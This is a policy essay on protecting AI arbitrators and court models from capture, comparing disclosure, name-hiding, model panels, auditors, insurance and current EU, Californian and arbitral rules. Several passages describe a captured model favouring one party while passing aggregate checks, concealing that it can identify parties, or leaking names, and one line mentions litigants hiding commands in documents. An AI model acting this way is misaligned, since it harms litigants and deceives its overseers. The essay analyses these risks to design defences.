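Legal scholars have proposed using a system's mistakes to test its operator's claims that secrecy prevents gaming or protects trade secrets. If the system is nearly always right, litigants can seldom exploit it, because the surest way to win is to have a good case. The operator may still have a fair claim to trade secrecy, since that accuracy probably cost money. If the system is often wrong, it contains little worth copying, and litigants can do little to make it less accurate. Claims for secrecy are hardest to judge when a system is moderately accurate. If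 its mistakes then fall mostly on one group, these scholars would presume that the operator is protecting itself and require it to disclose more unless it can explain the pattern.

Suppose independent arbitrators re-decide 500 of an arbitration company's cases and find that customers deserved to win 200 of them. The software ruled against the customer in 35 of those, or 17.5 per cent. Suppliers deserved to win the other 300, and the software ruled against them in 5, or under 2 per cent. The company has already tolerated many undeserved wins for suppliers, so it is hard to believe its claim that it keeps the software's instructions secret to stop suppliers from tailoring their briefs to them.

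The test works only if people can roughly agree on who should have won, which nobody had established in the Lemon experiment. It would also miss a loyalty that changes only a few rulings. Where people can't agree, an operator can at least publish how often each type of party wins. An operator that has never tried to measure its mistakes gives the public another reason to distrust it.

An operator could disclose different information to different people. It could publish its win rates and error rates, give the parties the model's version and instructions, and show training records only to an expert bound by a confidentiality order. The main drawback of disclosing the instructions is that litigants can use them to rehearse their arguments. Trade secrecy is a weak objection to disclosing them, since a sentence about "transport disruption" doesn't take years of research to write.

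### Hiding the parties' names

Hiding the parties' names from a model restrains a developer or state that has trained it to favour particular parties, because the model can't favour a supplier it doesn't recognise. Hiding names doesn't stop a company from choosing a model that favours all suppliers, or a litigant from hiding commands in a document.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, analyse how much to tell an AI whose aims are unknown. In their example, a doctor knows that a treatment would help 40 per cent of her patients, but not which ones. She gives the AI one more fact about each patient, which divides them into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how many in each group need the treatment. In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs it, nobody in the larger group does, and the AI reports this. A hostile AI could instead report that two-thirds of the larger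 group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. This is consistent with what the doctor knows, because two-thirds of 60 is 40, so she treats the whole of the larger group and helps no one.

A captured judge could pass a similar check. Suppose a court knows from experience that customers should win about 400 of every 1,000 disputes. The favoured supplier is involved in 100 of the 1,000 disputes, and customers deserve to win 40 of those. The model rejects all 40 claims, then grants 40 undeserved ones against other suppliers, so customers still win 400 cases in total.

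In Fudenberg and Liang's model, more information lets an honest AI do more good and a hostile one do more harm. They conclude that a designer who is unsure which kind she has should reveal facts that pick out rare groups with a high need for treatment, and leave everyone else in one large group. Suppose 25 per cent of patients need treatment, and a fact separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest. A hostile AI could then cause the wrong treatment of at most that 1 per cent. To get the other 99 per cent treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them needed it, which the doctor knows is false.

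The choice is easier in court because an honest judge seldom needs the parties' names. When identity matters, the operator can often reveal only the relevant fact, such as that the supplier and the haulier have the same owner. But *Friend or Foe* deals with an AI that makes a single decision and is either fully on the designer's side or fully against her. A captured judge may decide thousands of cases and be honest in most of them. The result therefore supports hiding names, but is little help in deciding how much of the evidence to hide.

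Even without the names, the model may recognise the supplier from its paperwork. An operator can measure this risk by taking disputes involving 100 suppliers in equal numbers, removing the names, and asking models from other developers to guess each supplier. They would be right 1 per cent of the time by chance. If they were right 40 per cent of the time, removing the names would probably fail to hide the supplier in a large share of real cases. The operator shouldn't rely on the deciding model's guesses, since a captured model might hide its ability to identify suppliers.

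Whoever removes the names can also leak them. If the captured model did this job, it could call the favoured supplier "Company A" and all the others "Company B". A simple program that picks the labels at random would prevent this, but the supplier could still identify itself through an agreed phrase in its standard terms. Someone also has to check the disguised files for mistakes, which will probably cost more than running the model. The hearing can stay public, because only the model has to work from the disguised file.

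### Drawing several models by lot

Ast, George and Dean propose lists of approved models and panels of several models, perhaps dozens. They compare these panels to the courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case.

Suppose each honest model errs in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the others, and the party that the captured model favours deserves to lose. The captured model alone would always decide wrongly. If it sits with two honest models, the panel decides wrongly when at least one of them errs, which happens 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, of the time. If it sits with four, at least two must err, which happens 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 5 per cent, of the time. A panel of three honest models would decide wrongly 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent, of the time.

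Drawing the panel by lot helps further. If a briber captures one model on a list of ten, it will sit on 30 per cent of three-member panels. The average error rate in these cases is 0.3 × 19 + 0.7 × 2.8, or about 7.7 per cent. If the briber captures a second model on the list, the rate rises to about 17 per cent, partly because one panel in 15 will contain both captured models and always be wrong.

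Real models' errors are unlikely to be independent, since developers train them on much of the same text and some train them on other models' answers. Suppose that every honest model errs on the same 5 per cent of cases, and that their remaining errors are independent. Each honest model still errs in 10 per cent of cases overall, but the panels perform differently than they would if all errors were independent.

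| Panel | All errors independent | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three honest models | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| One captured, two honest | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| One captured, four honest | 5.2% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One captured, eight honest | 0.5% | 5.0% | 10% |

Shared errors reduce the captured model's power in a panel of three. It can force a wrong result only when at least one of the two honest models errs, which happens less often when both err in the same cases. But shared errors make larger panels much less useful, because adding models cannot correct the 5 per cent of cases that all of them get wrong. Ast, George and Dean ask whether large panels could remove the need for parties to challenge a model, since individual biases would cancel out, but only independent biases would do so.

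A corrupt party can also create shared errors, for example by bribing a technician to add the same sentence to every model's instructions. Panels therefore limit the influence of a single developer, or of a company that would otherwise name one model in its contracts, but not of an operator or state that writes the instructions for every model. The people who approve the list of models also become targets for influence. If nine of the ten approved models interpret exclusion clauses in suppliers' favour, suppliers will have an advantage before nearly every panel, even if nobody has tampered with any of the models.

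At five cents a run, using five models instead of one would add about 20 cents to a case. The operator would also get a record of how each model voted. In a panel of three with one captured model, that model would be the lone dissenter in 81 per cent of the cases that the party it favours should lose. If all three models were honest, any given one would be alone in siding with that party in about 8 per cent of those cases. After 20 such cases, the difference would be clear to anyone with access to the voting record.

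### Auditors and insurers

An independent auditor can restrain the developer, the operator and the state, as long as none of them controls her income or what she sees. She can do less about litigants, whose tricks change from case to case.

Some proposals would have the state license private organisations to certify AI developers. Supporters argue that these organisations understand the technology better than legislators and that competition will keep the quality of their work high. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the American House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the developers would typically choose and pay them. These proposals are about the safety of advanced AI, but auditing a court's model this way would raise the same problem, because an auditor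 who needs repeat customers is in much the same position as an arbitrator who needs them.

Suppose a biased model has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one audit, and its developer can try five auditors and publish only a favourable result. If the audits are independent, the developer has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting a certificate.

A court or regulator could instead assign auditors by lot and pay them from a charge on every case. A €5 charge on 100,000 disputes a year would raise €500,000. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework also calls for pooled funding for evaluators. Fathom campaigns for licensed auditors, and Anthropic would be one of the companies they audit. Pooled funding makes an auditor less dependent on the developer, but she may depend on the government if it distributes the money. In public courts, the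 fund should probably be accountable to the legislature or the judges.

An auditor's access matters as much as her independence. She would need the log of changes to the instructions, the payment records of the people who made them, and the exact system that decides real cases. She should also be free to publish her findings without the operator's consent.

LawAI's alternative is to require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have a reason to assess the risk carefully because its own money would be at stake. For example, a hidden bias at an arbitration company might change 1 per cent of 100,000 rulings, each worth €3,000, and so cost customers €3 million. If the chance of such a bias in a given year is 2 per cent, the insurer's expected loss is €60,000. An audit that cost €20,000 and halved that chance would be worth paying for.

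One insurer could also cover several companies that use the same model. Another LawAI article compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes his house fire-resistant also protects his neighbours. He has no financial reason to count that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street does.

Insurers need information about a risk to price it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't tell which models their clients run, how clients govern those models, or whether the controls clients claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and according to CSIS the industry never developed a good way to verify clients' security.

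Insurers also have little reason to look for signs of capture in old cases, because they pay only when somebody proves a claim. An insurer that finds a bias in last year's rulings may have to compensate people who would otherwise never have complained. American law protects judges and arbitrators from being sued over their rulings, so lawmakers might have to create the liability before anyone could insure it.

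### Models that courts run themselves

Ho and Martin want the American federal courts to set up a shared test environment, where judges could put the same question to models from several developers and compare the answers. The courts would record each model's version, since an update might change the results. They would negotiate with developers as one large customer and require notice of important model changes.

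The contracts would also forbid developers to keep judges' material or train on it. Ho and Martin worry that an AI company involved in a lawsuit could read the judge's questions and adjust its strategy. But deleting all the material would destroy evidence of tampering, so the courts would have to keep their own logs.

Stanford University built a similar system by lightly modifying free software. One or two full-time engineers run it with some part-time and contract help, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 people. Many court systems could probably afford this. A test environment would help judges notice when a developer's model changes or behaves oddly, but it wouldn't stop the developer from interfering in a live case.

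If a court runs its own model, the developer can no longer change it. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing a model for sentencing, trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. Ho and Martin doubt that American courts have the technical staff to do this. They also note that a court would have to use open models, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones. A court that builds on someone else's public weights also inherits any loyalty hidden in them.

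This safeguard gives the state more power, which is a risk if the government is corrupt. A judiciary with its own budget and technicians would be better protected from the government, but not from corrupt senior judges like Michael Conahan in Luzerne County. A court that runs its own model should therefore let outsiders hold a copy and test it.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The category also includes software used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, so it can cover an AI arbitrator. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027.

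From then on, a developer will have to manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, document its versions, have it keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. Developers of court software assess their own compliance. Most of the documentation goes to operators and regulators. A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, but this doesn't clearly entitle her to the instructions. The Act lets developers change a model, though a substantial change requires a new assessment. Software that only prepares work for a human may be exempt from all these duties.

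California approved two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors must not have a financial or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill also banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention that ban. Without such a ban, an auditor who hopes to join the company soon after the audit has a reason to treat it leniently.

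The other law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets up a system of voluntary assessments by organisations that must be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. For now, neither law seems to require a court or an arbitration company to have its model audited.

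American courts mostly set their own policies on AI. The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025. The guidance is not public, but according to Ho and Martin it cautions judges against delegating their core functions. California's statewide rule lets individual courts ban generative AI. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges, about a fifth formally prohibited AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter had no official policy. A ban that everyone obeys removes the risk that the court's own model is captured. But a clerk can break the ban by using a chatbot on his phone, and then nobody records its version or instructions.

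Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) compares nine arbitration bodies as of February 2026. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, based in Britain, had the most detailed guideline. It stresses disclosure of AI use, says arbitrators must keep their independent judgment, and includes a template agreement for parties who want to limit AI use. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce advises against delegating decisions to AI. Vienna's arbitration centre disclaims liability for AI use by parties or arbitrators, so a victim of a captured model might be unable to sue the centre. The arbitration centres in London, Hong Kong and Dubai had no AI code of their own, and a task force at the International Chamber of Commerce had not yet published its work.

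Most of this guidance is meant for human arbitrators who use software as an aid. It addresses confidentiality and invented citations better than it addresses a company picking the model. None of the European, American or arbitration rules described here requires any of the six safeguards in full.

| Safeguard | Closest current rule | What the rules still don't demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed version | EU duty to keep logs and document versions, from December 2027 | An unchanged version, or proof of which one ran |
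| Disclosure | EU right to an explanation, from December 2027; Ciarb guideline on disclosing AI use | The exact version and instructions, given to the parties |
| Hidden names | None | Any concealment from the model |
| Panels drawn by lot | None | More than one model |
| Independent auditors | California's independence rules for auditors | An independent audit of the model that decides cases |
| Court-run models | None | A model or test environment under the court's control |

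Arbitration bodies could adopt most of these safeguards by changing their own rules, but bodies that depend on large customers may not want to. Lawmakers could start with disclosure. California already makes arbitration companies publish reports on their consumer cases, and it could require each report to name the model's version and give the fingerprint of its instructions. Researchers could then check whether consumers began to lose more often after an update.
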